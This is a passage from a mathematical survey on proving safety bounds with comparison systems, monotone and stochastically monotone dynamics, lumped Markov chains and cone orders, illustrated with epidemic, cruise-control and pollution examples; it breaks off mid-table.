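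*Viable Control of an Epidemiological Model* uses comparisons to decide whether fumigating mosquitoes can keep dengue below a cap. With h as the infected share of people and m as the infected share of mosquitoes, the equation for people is

dh/dt = a·m(1 − h) − γh,

where a measures transmission from mosquitoes to people and γ is the recovery rate. Since m is at most 1, dh/dt ≤ a(1 − h) − γh. If h starts at or below a/(a + γ), it therefore stays there without any tracking of mosquitoes. A cap at or above this level needs no extra fumigation.

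Fumigating at the maximum rate throughout gives fewer infections at every moment than any other schedule, so it sets a lower bound on infections. If infections still settle above the cap under maximum fumigation, no schedule can keep them below it, unless there is no infection at the start. Between these two cases, the answer depends on how many people and mosquitoes are infected initially.

### Comparison as a rule of logic

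Panja and Platzer turn comparison arguments into rules of differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proving properties of systems that combine differential equations with discrete decisions. Their vector rule gives lower bounds. It compares quantities h that depend on the system's state with the solution z of dz/dt = η(z, t), and it concludes that h ≥ z at all times, under four conditions:

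- h ≥ z at the start.
- η satisfies the Kamke condition.
- η is locally Lipschitz, meaning that it meets a Lipschitz condition near every point.
- dh/dt ≥ η(h, t) along every run of the original system.

To prove a cap on c, one sets h = −c and reverses the signs. If η is a polynomial, the second and third conditions are statements of real arithmetic, which an algorithm can decide.

In their example of adaptive cruise control, the analyst needs only a bound on the following car's speed, not a full model of its controller. Let h be the gap to the car in front minus the minimum safe gap. Suppose the following car never drives faster than the lead car's speed plus λh, for some λ > 0. Then dh/dt ≥ −λh, so h is always at least h(0)e^(−λt), which is positive if h(0) is. For example, if λ is 0.1 per second, the lead car is travelling at 25 metres per second and h is 30 metres, the following car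 may drive at up to 28 metres per second. The argument covers every controller that respects this bound, including a learned one.

Panja and Platzer derived their rules on paper and did not machine-check any of their results. They leave the implementation in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, to future work. Related methods have some software support. *Vector Barrier Certificates and Comparison Systems* (Sogokon, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2018) used comparison systems to prove that trajectories never enter an unsafe region. Platzer's *Sound Invariant Generation for Continuous and Hybrid Systems* describes a toolbox that searches for invariants (properties that stay true once they are true) for use in KeYmaera X.

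A machine check of the printed proof would be worthwhile, because at least one step does not follow from the stated conditions. That step assumes that the solution of a locally Lipschitz comparison system stays bounded over any finite period, but dz/dt = z² is locally Lipschitz, and its solution from z = 1 becomes infinite after one unit of time. The proof needs a repair, but the comparison theorem is unaffected because it concerns only times at which both solutions exist. If the solution used as an upper bound becomes infinite, the comparison gives no information from that time on.

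Their further rule for control invariance, which concerns whether any input can keep a system safe, also has a problem if read literally. The premise requires a suitable input at each state, which may differ between states, but the conclusion is that one fixed input works throughout. For example, a drain that has to match a steadily rising inflow has a right setting at every moment, but no single setting works for the whole period.

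### Finding F

In principle, there is a formula for the best F, of the same form as the one for the smallest monotone model g in the previous section. For each coarse variable cᵢ, take

Fᵢ(z) = sup { dcᵢ/dt at x : cᵢ(x) = zᵢ and cⱼ(x) ≤ zⱼ for every other j }.

Fᵢ(z) is the fastest that cᵢ can rise over all fine states where cᵢ = zᵢ and cⱼ ≤ zⱼ for every other j. Raising another zⱼ only adds fine states to this set, so F satisfies the Kamke condition. No smaller function that satisfies the condition gives a valid bound. The analyst can use F directly if it is finite and Lipschitz, or otherwise use any larger finite, Lipschitz function that satisfies the Kamke condition.

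The bound is loose mainly because the comparison system takes the supremum, the worst case over hidden detail, again at every instant. A real system needs time to move from one fine state to another, but the comparison system in effect allows it to jump to whichever compatible state is worst for the next moment. This is why the bound on H in the ponds grew without limit. With several coarse variables, the worst fine state for one can also differ from the worst for another, and the comparison system allows both at once.

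The supremum is often hard to compute, so analysts use cruder inequalities that they can prove. One of Coogan's examples contains the equation dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, where the effect of x₂ grows with x₁. On the scale log(1 + x₁), that effect becomes x₂ · x₁/(1 + x₁), which is never more than x₂. This change of scale gives a simpler comparison system, which Coogan uses to prove that the original system is stable.

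For systems with polynomial equations, a computer can search for F. Kundu and Anghel (2015), in *Computation of Linear Comparison Equations for Stability Analysis of Interconnected Systems*, use sum-of-squares optimisation, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. They note that such methods become intractable for Lyapunov functions of systems with more than about six to eight variables. They therefore divide the network into subsystems and find a Lyapunov function Vᵢ for each one in isolation. They then look for a comparison matrix, one row at a time:

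1. For subsystem i, require that dVᵢ/dt ≤ Σⱼ aᵢⱼVⱼ, where the sum runs over the subsystem and its neighbours.
2. Require aᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every neighbour j, which gives the Kamke condition.
3. Among all rows that meet these requirements, choose the one with the smallest sum.

If every row sum is negative, the comparison system is stable. The rows can be computed in parallel, and the difficulty depends mainly on the size of the largest neighbourhood rather than the size of the network. Kundu and Anghel demonstrate the method on a randomly generated network of two-variable Van der Pol systems.

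An older approach bounds each subsystem's decay and each interaction separately, then combines the results. The combined bound can be looser than necessary because the separate worst cases may occur at different states. For example, an interaction's strength may depend on both subsystems, but the older approach uses only the size of the neighbour.

These inequalities usually hold only in a limited region, for example where every Vᵢ is at most some γᵢ, so the analyst also has to show that the system can't leave that region. This follows if the comparison system starts above the true values and stays strictly below every γᵢ. To leave the region, the true system would first have to overtake the comparison system, which it can't do while the inequalities hold.

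Facts the analyst has already proved can tighten F by excluding some hidden states. Suppose a separate argument shows that pond 2 never holds more than 12.5 kg. Then dH/dt ≤ 13 − 0.26H, a bound that depends only on H and gives the correct limit of 50. In the SIR model, S never rises, so if at most half the population is susceptible at the start, 2S − 1 is never positive and infections never increase. The logistic bound would still allow them to approach 50%.

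The real system may be safe even if the comparison system exceeds the safety limit. Some reduced models, such as those of Tran and colleagues, have two-sided error bounds. If such a model exceeds the limit by more than its error bound, the original system is unsafe. With a one-sided comparison, the analyst has to look for a fine state that leads to a violation, or refine F and try again.

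## Random world models and bounds on probabilities

So far, the starting state and the inputs have determined a single future. World models in guaranteed-safe AI return probability distributions instead, because weather, equipment failures and human choices are partly random. This complicates premise 3, because a river that starts cleaner than another can still end up dirtier if worse storms hit it. The dynamics therefore can't preserve the order of states in every case, but they can preserve an order on distributions.

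### Ordering distributions

An event is *upward-closed* if, whenever it holds in one state, it also holds in every higher state. Having at least 5 kg at the intake is such an event, unlike having exactly 5 kg. A distribution μ lies below ν in the *stochastic order*, written μ ≤st ν, if no upward-closed event is more likely under μ than under ν.

Suppose pollution at a site is low, medium or high each day (states 1, 2 and 3). To compare two distributions in the stochastic order, we need to check only two upward-closed events, "2 or 3" and "3". Their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2 under the distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and 0.8 and 0.5 under (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), so the first distribution lies below the second. They are 0.4 and 0.3 under (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), so neither this distribution nor the first lies below the other.

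Equivalently, μ ≤st ν if every monotone function has an average under μ that is no higher than its average under ν. The function that equals 1 on an upward-closed event and 0 elsewhere is monotone, and its average is the probability of the event. Conversely, the average of a non-negative function f is

E f = ∫₀^∞ P(f > s) ds,

and if f is monotone, each event f > s is upward-closed.

A third description uses a *coupling* of μ and ν, which is a way of generating two random states together so that the first has distribution μ and the second has distribution ν. Kamae, Krengel and O'Brien (1977), in *Stochastic Inequalities on Partially Ordered Spaces*, derive from a result of Strassen that μ ≤st ν exactly when some coupling always puts the first state at or below the second. Such a coupling describes how to turn μ into ν by moving probability only upward.

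One random number between 0 and 1 is enough to draw a state from each of the two ranked distributions above. The first state is 1 if the number is below 0.5, 2 if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and 3 otherwise. The second state uses the same number with lower cut-offs, 0.2 and 0.5, so it is never below the first.

### Monotone Markov chains

In a *Markov chain*, the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state. Row i of the transition matrix P lists the probabilities of moving from state i to each state. A chain is *stochastically monotone* if row i lies below row j in the stochastic order whenever i ≤ j. *Quantitative Convergence Rates for Stochastically Monotone Markov Chains* (Kamihigashi and Stachurski, 2024) describes this property as "larger states shift up transition probabilities".

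A monotone Markov chain can bound another chain that isn't monotone. Bušić and Fourneau (2006), in *Bounds based on lumpable matrices for partially ordered state space*, state the classical theorem for chains X and Y with transition matrices P and Q. If X starts below Y in the stochastic order, each row of P lies below the same row of Q in that order, and at least one of the chains is monotone, then X stays below Y at every later time. If both chains have long-run distributions, these are ordered the same way.

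When Q is the monotone one, the proof takes one line. If today's distributions satisfy u ≤st v, then tomorrow's satisfy

uP ≤st uQ ≤st vQ.

The first step compares the rows, and the second uses the fact that Q is monotone. As with deterministic comparison systems, the real dynamics need not preserve order as long as the bounding model does.

For a monotone harm function h, this means that the expected harm E h(Xₜ) is at most E h(Yₜ). The probability that h(Xₜ) reaches a threshold H is also at most the probability that h(Yₜ) does, because the set of states with h(x) ≥ H is upward closed. If Y starts at the dominating state, both bounds hold for every compatible starting state of X and for any random mixture of them.

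These bounds may take a long time to fall from their starting values. In *Rapid Mixing of Glauber Dynamics for Monotone Systems via Entropic Independence*, Feng and Yang (2025) study chains that repeatedly redraw one of many on–off variables, given the others. In the Ising model, a standard example in which neighbours tend to agree, a chain that starts with every variable on may need exponentially long to reach a state in which most are off. For a related model, they prove that a chain with the same start approaches its long-run distribution in time nearly proportional to the number of variables.

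### Blocks of states

A detailed model can have too many states to solve, so an analyst may want to *lump* them into blocks and track only which block the model is in. The sequence of blocks is a Markov chain for every starting distribution only if all states in a block have the same probability of moving to each of the other blocks. A chain that meets this condition is called *lumpable*.

Suppose the three-state site follows this chain:

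| Current state | Next day's probabilities | Chance of 2 or 3 | Chance of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If high pollution (state 3) is the only harmful state, states 1 and 2 are both harmless, but the chain isn't lumpable with those two states in one block, because state 3 follows state 1 with probability 0.2 and state 2 with probability 0.1. The chance of returning to state 3 therefore depends on the site's history as well as its current block. On the first day after leaving state 3, the site is in state 1 with probability 0.4, and the chance that it returns to state 3 the next day is 14%. If it stays out for a second day, that chance rises to about 16.5%.

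Exact lumpability is uncommon. Askarian, Xu and Faragó (2018), in *Utilizing Network Structure to Bound the Convergence Rate*, write that "one has to be quite lucky" to find it in a real chain. Symmetry can produce it. Yang and Fourneau (2026), in *Strong aggregation of the Markov chains associated with matching models*, study systems in which arriving items wait for a compatible partner, a type of model first used for kidney exchange. If a rotation leaves the compatibility network, arrival rates and matching rule unchanged, the analyst can lump all states that are rotations of each other. Sites along a river usually differ too much to have this kind of symmetry.

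An analyst can instead accept an inexact model and bound the size of its error. *Formal error bounds for the state space reduction of Markov chains* (Michel and Siegle, 2025) does this for distributions at a given time. Another solution is to use the stochastic order to build a lumpable chain whose errors are all in the safe direction.

### Raising the tail sums

Truffet (2000), in *Reduction techniques for discrete-time Markov chains on totally ordered state space*, combined stochastic comparison with lumping to bound monotone functions of a chain. Fourneau and Pekergin, in *An Algorithmic Approach to Stochastic Bounds*, describe algorithms that do this for any finite chain with totally ordered states, starting from an algorithm by Abu-Amsha and Vincent. These algorithms use *tail sums*, the probabilities of moving to a given state or any higher one, such as the last two columns of the table.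 If each block consists of consecutive states, the procedure is as follows.

1. Go down the rows in order. Replace each tail sum with the larger of its own value and the value just calculated for the row above. The chain is now monotone.
2. For each block, find the chance of moving from its last row to each destination block or higher. Give every row in the block these same chances, and raise any other tail sum that has become smaller than the one for a higher state. The chain is now lumpable as well.
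3. Subtract neighbouring tail sums to recover the probabilities, and merge each block into a single state.

Step 1 gives the smallest monotone matrix that lies above P. In the example, the second row violates monotonicity because its tail sums, 0.4 and 0.1, are below those of the first row. Raising them to 0.5 and 0.2 turns the second row into a copy of the first. The third row needs no change. States 1 and 2 now behave identically, so step 2 has nothing to do, and the merged chain has two states. It moves from {1, 2} to {3} with probability 0.2 and stays in {3} with probability 0.5. The long-run probability p of state 3 in this chain satisfies

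p = 0.2(1 − p) + 0.5p,

so p = 0.2/0.7, or about 0.286.

Every row of the original chain gives state 2 a probability of 0.3, so its long-run probability is also 0.3, which leaves 0.7 − p for state 1. The true value of p therefore satisfies p = 0.2(0.7 − p) + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.5p, which gives about 0.243. The bound is higher because it treats the site as being in state 1, the more dangerous of the two, whenever it is in the block. Lowering the first row to match the second gives a lower bound of 0.167 in the same way.

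If the regulator tolerates high pollution on 25% of days, the site complies, but a bound of 0.286 doesn't prove it. The analyst can tighten the bound by using longer time steps. A chain that records every second day has the same long-run distribution, and its chances of moving to state 3 are 0.23, 0.20 and 0.32 from states 1, 2 and 3. The chances from states 1 and 2 are closer together than in the daily chain, and the bound falls to about 0.253. Three-day steps give 0.246, which is low enough to prove compliance. Fourneau and Pekergin report that such transformations never worsen the long-run bound. But the analyst has to calculate the multi-day probabilities from the full chain, which may be too large for this.

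For the merged chain alone, the procedure sets the chance of moving from block A to block B or higher to the highest such chance from any state in A or a lower block. This rule has the same form as the best F for a deterministic comparison system. In *Computational methods for stochastic relations and Markovian couplings*, Leskelä (2009) notes that the two processes can have different state spaces, so an analyst can compare a function of a detailed state, such as a total, directly with a small chain.

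The rule also covers an AI system that chooses among several actions. The analyst takes the highest chance over all states in A or lower blocks and all available actions. This bound holds for every policy, including one that remembers the past, because no action at any step can have a chance above these maximums. For example, suppose a controller can replace the second row with (0.7, 0.05, 0.25). The merged chain then moves to state 3 with probability 0.25, and the long-run bound is 0.333. If the controller always chose the new row, the actual long-run value would be 0.303.

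### Large chains and rare events

Fourneau and Pekergin test their method on a network buffer that holds 80 packets of two priorities. When the buffer is full, an arriving high-priority packet pushes out a low-priority one if there is one, so high-priority packets are rarely lost. The model tracks the exact number of low-priority packets only up to a limit F, and merges states with more than F. With F = 10, the number of states falls from 3,321 to 798, and the bound on high-priority losses per time slot is 9.5 × 10⁻¹³, close to the exact value of 8.9 × 10⁻¹³. With F = 2, the bound rises to about 10⁻⁶, roughly a million times too high.

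Blocks that hide the path to failure can make a bound useless. Suppose a machine is normal, degraded or failed, with daily probabilities

- (0.999, 0.001, 0) if normal,
- (0.9, 0, 0.1) if degraded,
- (0.5, 0, 0.5) if failed.

This chain is monotone, and the machine is in the failed state on about 0.02% of days. If the analyst lumps normal with degraded, the merged chain fails with probability 0.1 on every working day, as if the machine were always degraded. The resulting bound is 16.7%, more than 800 times the true figure. Lumping degraded with failed also gives a two-state model, but its bound is 0.2%, only ten times the true figure.

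Bušić and Fourneau preserve this kind of detail in a model of a computer system with 36 components and about 9 × 10¹⁰ states. They keep all 1,312,200 states in which the system works and group the rest into 35 blocks by number of faults. Their algorithm works from a list of possible failures and repairs, without generating the full matrix. It took 182 seconds on an ordinary computer.

Making a chain monotone can produce a vacuous bound even without lumping. In one five-state example from Fourneau and Pekergin, the original chain spends about 46% of its time in the top two states. The monotone chain never leaves those states once it reaches them, so the bound on the time spent there is 100%.

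If harm is convex, a weaker order called the *increasing convex order* may give a tighter bound. It compares averages only for functions that are both monotone and convex. Ben Mamoun, Bušić and colleagues expect it to give more accurate results in *Increasing Convex Monotone Markov Chains*, but its monotonicity condition is more complex. Fourneau and Pekergin's basic algorithm for this order can fail, and in one example it returns 1.05 as a probability. The order also can't bound the chance of exceeding most thresholds, because a function that jumps from 0 to 1 and then stays flat isn't convex.

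### Partially ordered states

The tail-sum method requires a total order, but lists of amounts at several sites are only partially ordered. With n totally ordered states, there are n − 1 tail sums to compare, but Bušić and Fourneau show that the number of upward-closed events under a partial order can grow like 2ⁿ. For example, six sites that are each either clean or contaminated have 64 joint states but more than 7.8 million upward-closed events.

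An analyst can compare two given distributions by searching for a coupling instead of checking every event. The search is a network-flow problem in which probability must move from one distribution to the other along upward links only. Standard algorithms solve it in time polynomial in the number of states.

Building a bound is harder because two distributions may have no smallest upper bound. For example, there might be two sites. Under the first distribution, both are contaminated with probability ½ and both are clean otherwise. Under the second, exactly one is contaminated, and each is equally likely to be the one. Any upper bound on these two distributions must have both sites contaminated with probability at least ½ and at least one contaminated with probability 1. One such bound has both sites contaminated with probability ½ and only the first contaminated otherwise. Another is the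 same except that only the second is contaminated otherwise. Neither bound lies below the other, and no valid bound lies below both.

Forcing the states into a total order avoids these problems but loosens the bound. Bušić and Fourneau give a five-state chain that is monotone in a partial order but not in a total order that extends it. The top state's long-run probability is 0.188, and the tail-sum method gives an upper bound of 0.228 on it.

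If the chain is already monotone in the partial order, they propose a simpler method, which finds a state above all the members of each block and uses that state's row for the whole block. This applies the idea of a dominating state to each block separately.

### One day at a time or the whole path

A bound on each day's distribution doesn't bound the chance that something bad ever happens. Suppose one machine fails on each day with probability 0.1, independently of other days. Another is permanently broken with probability 0.1 and otherwise never fails. The two have the same distribution on any given day, so each lies below the other in the stochastic order. But over 30 days, the first machine has a 96% chance of failing at least once, while the second has a 10% chance.

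*Comparison Inequalities and Fastest-Mixing Markov Chains* (Fill and Kahn, 2013) defines domination in this day-by-day way. *Stochastic Partial Ordering* (Kamae and Krengel, 1978) studies when distributions that rise over time can come from a process whose state never falls. Even if such a process exists, that wouldn't settle the safety question, because the real process could have the same daily distributions and still go up and down.

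The theorem for monotone chains does extend to whole paths, because its conditions compare transitions as well as distributions. If x ≤ y, the row of P for x lies below the row of Q for y, so a coupling can keep the next states in order. Repeating this each day keeps the two paths in order. Leskelä states the corresponding result for continuous time, that two processes preserve an order from every ordered pair of starting states exactly when some coupling of them never breaks it.

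For the three-state site, the chance of reaching state 3 within a week from state 1 or 2 is therefore at most 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79%. The true probabilities are 73% from state 1 and 69% from state 2. The chains with two-day and three-day steps improve the long-run bound but can't replace the daily chain for this one-week bound, because the site could reach state 3 on a day they skip.

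## Choosing the partial order

The bounds for deterministic dynamics have so far used the componentwise order. Some systems break this order but preserve another. For example, the acid and alkali that neutralise each other preserve the order in which a higher state has more acid and *less* alkali. A higher starting state always leads to more acid and less alkali later, so the worst start for the acid has the most acid and the least alkali. If every batch starts with at most 5 units of acid and at least 2 of alkali, one simulation from (5, 2) shows that the acid in every batch falls towards 3 units or lower. The monotone model that leaves out the reaction shows only that the acid never exceeds 5 units.

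### Cones and dual cones

A *cone* K is a set of directions that count as upward. It contains the sum of any two of its members and every non-negative multiple of a member. State x ranks at or below y if y − x lies in K. The componentwise order comes from the cone of all vectors without negative components.

K must not contain both a nonzero vector and its negative, because otherwise two different states could each rank below the other. A cone is *proper* if it is also closed and has a nonempty interior.

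The *dual cone* K* is the set of vectors λ for which ⟨λ, v⟩ ≥ 0 for all v in K, where ⟨λ, v⟩ = λ₁v₁ + … + λₙvₙ. Each λ in K* gives the weights of a linear score that never falls when the state rises. If K is the set of non-negative vectors, K* is the same set, so harm functions with non-negative weights are monotone componentwise.

The same cone has to satisfy all three premises of the safety argument:

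1. Some state m lies above all compatible states, so m − x is in K for every compatible x.
2. The gradient of harm (the list of its partial derivatives) is in K* at every state.
3. The dynamics preserve the order.

Huang, Yi and Zou (2005), in *On dynamics of generalized competitive and cooperative systems*, use a test for premise 3 that works for any proper cone. Let A be the Jacobian at some state. The test requires that

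if v is in K, λ is in K* and ⟨λ, v⟩ = 0, then ⟨λ, Av⟩ ≥ 0.

If this holds at every state, and the domain contains the line segment between any two ordered states, the flow is monotone. To see why, let v be the difference between two nearby trajectories. v can leave K only through the boundary, where some score ⟨λ, v⟩ is zero, and the condition stops that score from becoming negative. For the componentwise order, the test reduces to the Kamke condition. In discrete time, v can jump over the boundary, so the Jacobian must map all of K into K.

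A wider cone makes more pairs of states comparable, so the dominating state can lie closer to the compatible states and give a tighter bound. But a wider cone also has a smaller dual cone, so fewer harm functions are monotone.

### Reversing some of the variables

*Orthant orders* reverse the direction of some variables and keep the rest. Give variable i the label sᵢ = +1 if more of it counts as higher, and −1 if less does. The dynamics preserve the order exactly when

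sᵢsⱼ · ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ ≥ 0 for all i ≠ j.

Two variables need the same label if they raise each other and opposite labels if they lower each other. Huang and colleagues recall a population model in which species cooperate within each of two groups and compete across them. Reversing the order for one group makes the model monotone.

There are 2ⁿ ways to label n variables, but the analyst doesn't have to try them all:

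1. Find the sign of ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ for every pair of different variables. If a derivative is positive at some states and negative at others, no orthant order works.
2. Link two variables if either affects the other, and give the link the sign of the effect. If the effects in the two directions have opposite signs, no orthant order works.
3. Label one variable + and spread labels from it along a spanning tree, a set of links that connects all the variables without closing a loop. Keep the label across a positive link and switch it across a negative one.
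4. Check the remaining links. Positive links must join equal labels and negative links opposite ones. If every link passes, the labels define an order that the dynamics preserve. A link that fails closes a loop with an odd number of negative links, and no orthant order works.

Once the signs are known, this takes time proportional to the number of variables plus the number of links. If the variables form several unconnected groups, the analyst repeats step 3 for each group.

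*Algorithmic and Complexity Results for Decompositions of Biological Networks into Monotone Subsystems* includes a model of testosterone whose substances can't be given consistent signs. The first substance promotes the second, the second promotes the third, and the third suppresses the first. If the first substance gets a +, the other two must also get a +, but the suppressing link requires the third and the first to have opposite signs.

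If a connected network passes the test, the analyst can change its labels only by reversing all of them at once. The dynamics therefore determine the order up to this reversal, and the analyst has to check whether harm is monotone in it. A reversed variable also needs a minimum, rather than a maximum, for any state to dominate all the compatible ones.

### Cruise control and left turns

*Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) uses an orthant order for adaptive cruise control. The variables are the gap between the two cars, the following car's speed and the lead car's speed. The gap changes at a rate equal to the lead car's speed minus the following car's speed, so the following car's speed gets a + and the other two variables get a −. A higher state has a shorter gap, a faster following car and a slower lead car.

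This order also suits the specification, which requires the gap to be at least the worst-case braking distance. If that distance never falls as the following car's speed rises, the safe states form a lower set. Sonmez and colleagues extend the order to a five-variable model by adding each car's torque, which gets the same label as that car's speed.

Suppose sensors put the gap at 40 to 50 metres, the following car's speed at 24 to 26 metres per second, and the lead car's speed at 23 to 27. The dominating state is (40, 26, 23). If the speeds stay constant, the gap shrinks to 25 metres in 5 seconds. The highest state in the componentwise order is (50, 26, 27), from which the gap grows to 55 metres over the same time.

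The specification can also decide between an order and its reverse. Sonmez and colleagues consider a car that turns left across oncoming traffic. Being further forward or faster is more dangerous if the car has to wait for an oncoming car, but less dangerous if it has to turn before the oncoming car arrives. In their simulation, the car waits for one oncoming car and then turns before the next. They calculate a safe set for each requirement but do not claim that the car can always stay in both, because the two orders are opposite and there may be no single control input that satisfies both requirements.

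### A cone around the slow eigenvector

Suppose a plant discharges a pollutant into a pond, and a controller reduces the discharge rate when the concentration in the pond is high. Let x₁ and x₂ be the deviations of the discharge rate and the concentration from their normal values, with

dx₁/dt = −4x₁ − x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂.

More discharge raises the concentration, but a higher concentration lowers the discharge. The two effects have opposite signs, so no orthant order works.

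Another cone works. The matrix with rows (−4, −1) and (1, −1) has eigenvalues −1.38 and −3.62. A deviation along the slow eigenvector, (−0.38, 1), shrinks at rate 1.38 without changing direction, and the part of a deviation along the fast eigenvector, (−2.62, 1), shrinks faster. Differences between trajectories therefore turn towards the slow eigenvector or its opposite, and a cone around the slow eigenvector can keep differences that start inside it from leaving.

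Let K have the edges (1, 0) and (−1, 1). It contains the directions in which neither x₂ nor x₁ + x₂ falls. The boundary test needs one check per edge:

- For v = (1, 0), the relevant score is λ = (0, 1). Av is (−4, 1), so ⟨λ, Av⟩ = 1.
- For v = (−1, 1), the relevant score is λ = (1, 1). Av is (3, −2), so ⟨λ, Av⟩ = 1.

Both values are positive, so the dynamics preserve this order. The harm x₁ + x₂ has gradient (1, 1), which lies in K*, so it is monotone. The harm x₁ rises along (1, 0) and falls along (−1, 1), so it isn't monotone under K or its reverse.

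If both deviations start between −1 and 1, the dominating state under K is (1, 1). A simulation from (1, 1) shows that x₁ + x₂ is at most 0.28 after one unit of time. This bound is exact because (1, 1) is a possible starting state. But the same simulation ends with x₁ = −0.11, while one from (−1, −1) ends with x₁ = 0.11. Using this order for the harm x₁ would therefore miss the worst case.

An analyst who cares about x₁ can use a different cone around the negative of the slow eigenvector. The next table lists two such cones. The dynamics preserve both, and x₁ is monotone under each.

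| Upward directions | Dominating state | Bound on x₁ after one unit of time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ doesn't fall, x₁ + x₂ doesn't rise | (1, −3) | 0.29 |
| x₁ doesn't fall, x₁ + 2x₂ doesn't rise | (1, −2) | 0.19 |

The true worst case is 0.11. The cone in the second row is wider, which brings the dominating state closer to the possible starts.

No single order works for both harms, so the analyst has to bound each one separately, with its own order. The Krein–Rutman theorem, which *Constructive solution of the common invariant cone problem* (Mejstrik and Protasov, 2025) builds on, implies that every proper cone these dynamics preserve contains the slow eigenvector or its opposite. Moving along the slow eigenvector raises x₁ + x₂ but lowers x₁.

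### Ruling out every fixed cone

The Krein–Rutman theorem also gives a quick test for ruling out fixed proper cones. If the dynamics preserve such a cone, the Jacobian at every state has a real eigenvalue at least as large as the real part of every other eigenvalue. If a complex pair has a larger real part than every real eigenvalue, small differences keep rotating, and some eventually leave any proper cone.

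At the peak of the earlier SIR epidemic (S = 0.5, I = 0.153), the Jacobian has rows (−0.31, −1) and (0.31, 0), and its eigenvalues are about −0.15 ± 0.53i. Because these are complex, no fixed cone in S and I can work on a region that includes the peak.

The same cone K also has to work for the Jacobians at all states. If two matrices pass the boundary test for K, so does every sum of non-negative multiples of them, and each such sum must have a real rightmost eigenvalue. The plant and pond matrix passes the eigenvalue test, and so does the matrix with rows (−1, −1) and (1, −4). But their average has rows (−2.5, −1) and (1, −2.5), with eigenvalues −2.5 ± i, so no fixed cone works for a system whose Jacobian takes both values.

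Kousoulidis and Forni (2019), in *Finding cones for K-cooperative systems*, turn this into a screening method for strict order preservation, in which every upward difference moves into the interior of the cone. They sample Jacobians at random states and check that each has a single real eigenvalue larger than the real parts of all the others. They choose a sign for the corresponding eigenvectors of each Jacobian and its transpose. If a common cone exists, some choice of signs gives each of these transpose eigenvectors a positive inner product with each of the Jacobian eigenvectors.

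A single failure in the screening rules out all fixed cones, but passing doesn't prove that one exists. The screening needs only an eigenvalue calculation per sample and a matrix multiplication, so it takes little compute even for fairly large systems.

### New coordinates and conserved quantities

The eigenvalue test rules out fixed cones only in the chosen coordinates. Away from equilibria, a nonlinear change of coordinates can alter the eigenvalues and reveal an order. In the SIR model, for example, one can replace I with the constant quantity q = I + S − ½ ln S, which gives

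dS/dt = −2S(q − S + ½ ln S), dq/dt = 0.

The only link runs from q to S and is negative, so the labelling test succeeds with + for q and − for S. If one start has a higher q and a lower S than another, its S stays lower. This order can bound the share of people who have ever been infected, 1 − S, but not the share currently infected, because for a given q that share first rises and then falls as S decreases.

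Linear changes are simpler. In the plant example, let p = x₂ and r = x₁ + x₂. Then

dp/dt = −2p + r

dr/dt = p − 3r,

which satisfies the Kamke condition. The same works for any cone with exactly as many edges as there are variables, because its order is the componentwise order in suitable coordinates.

Saoud and colleagues point out that conservation laws and reaction coordinates, which measure how far each chemical reaction has progressed, can also reveal hidden monotonicity. They give several cell signalling cascades as examples. A simple case is a pollutant that binds reversibly to a treatment agent and forms a harmless compound. Let a, b and c be the amounts of free pollutant, free agent and compound. The compound forms at rate kab and breaks up at rate lc. The link between a and b is negative and the other two links are positive, so no orthant order works for (a, b, c).

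However, binding changes neither the total amount of pollutant, P = a + c, nor the total amount of agent, B = b + c. Substituting these gives

da/dt = −ka(B − P + a) + l(P − a).

This rate rises with P and falls with B, and both totals stay constant, so the system in (a, P, B) preserves the order with labels +, + and −. Harm is also monotone if it is the amount of free pollutant. The worst case has the most pollutant, all of it free at the start, and the least agent. A single simulation of this case bounds the harm for every other initial split between free and bound pollutant.

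Finding coordinates like these usually requires some insight into the system. Once the analyst has them, the labelling test is as fast as before.

### Searching for a cone

If no convenient coordinates are available, a computer can search for a *polyhedral* cone, which has finitely many edges. One can describe the cone by its edges or by its flat faces, but Kousoulidis and Forni note that converting between the two descriptions takes a lot of computation in more than three dimensions.

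To test a given polyhedral cone, the analyst writes Ar, for each edge r, as a combination of all the edges in which only r may have a negative coefficient. In the plant example, A(1, 0) = −3(1, 0) + 1(−1, 1), which is allowed. *An Optimization Approach to Verifying and Synthesizing K-Cooperative Systems* (2019) shows that linear programming can find such combinations, so the test is fast even with many edges. To test the harm function, the analyst checks that it doesn't decrease along any edge.

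The Jacobian of a nonlinear system varies, so Kousoulidis and Forni choose a finite set of matrices whose non-negative combinations include every possible Jacobian, and run one linear program for each matrix. If 20 derivatives vary independently, each between two limits, the obvious set has 2²⁰ matrices, or about a million.

Finding the cone is much harder than testing it. Kousoulidis and Forni start from a narrow cone around the dominant eigenvectors of all the matrices. They apply a short time step of each system to the cone's edges, push the results slightly outward and add them as new edges. They repeat this until the cone passes the test. If the cone becomes too wide or the iterations run out, the search stops without an answer. They do not prove that the search always finds a cone if one exists.

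They tried it on a network of agents that each move towards their neighbours, except that two of the links can become repulsive. Repulsion makes some off-diagonal derivatives negative. The resulting cone had 52 edges, and they used it to prove that the agents still reach agreement when the repulsion stays within certain limits. When they gave the agents inertia, the cone had 11,738 edges and took 10 hours to compute. With a third of that inertia, it had 4,278 edges and took 20 minutes.

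Once someone has found a cone, reusing it takes little computation. In a three-variable model of a motor and a nonlinear spring, the cone covered spring slopes between −2 and 5. When Kousoulidis and Forni increased the damping from 5 to 8, they needed only linear programming to show that the same cone covered slopes between −2.6 and 6.1.

No algorithm can decide, for every set of four integer matrices, whether the matrices all map some common proper cone into itself. Mejstrik and Protasov cite a proof of this, which uses matrices that share an invariant subspace. They believe the problem is also undecidable for matrices that don't share one, but this is unproven.

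Their algorithms nevertheless work well in small dimensions. They generated pairs of random matrices, kept the pairs in which both matrices passed the eigenvalue test for discrete time, and searched for a common cone. For eight or more variables, constructing a cone usually took too long, so they only tried to prove that no common cone exists.

| Variables | Pairs tested | No common cone | Cone found | Unresolved |
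| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 114 | 37 | 77 | 0 |
| 3 | 243 | 156 | 87 | 0 |
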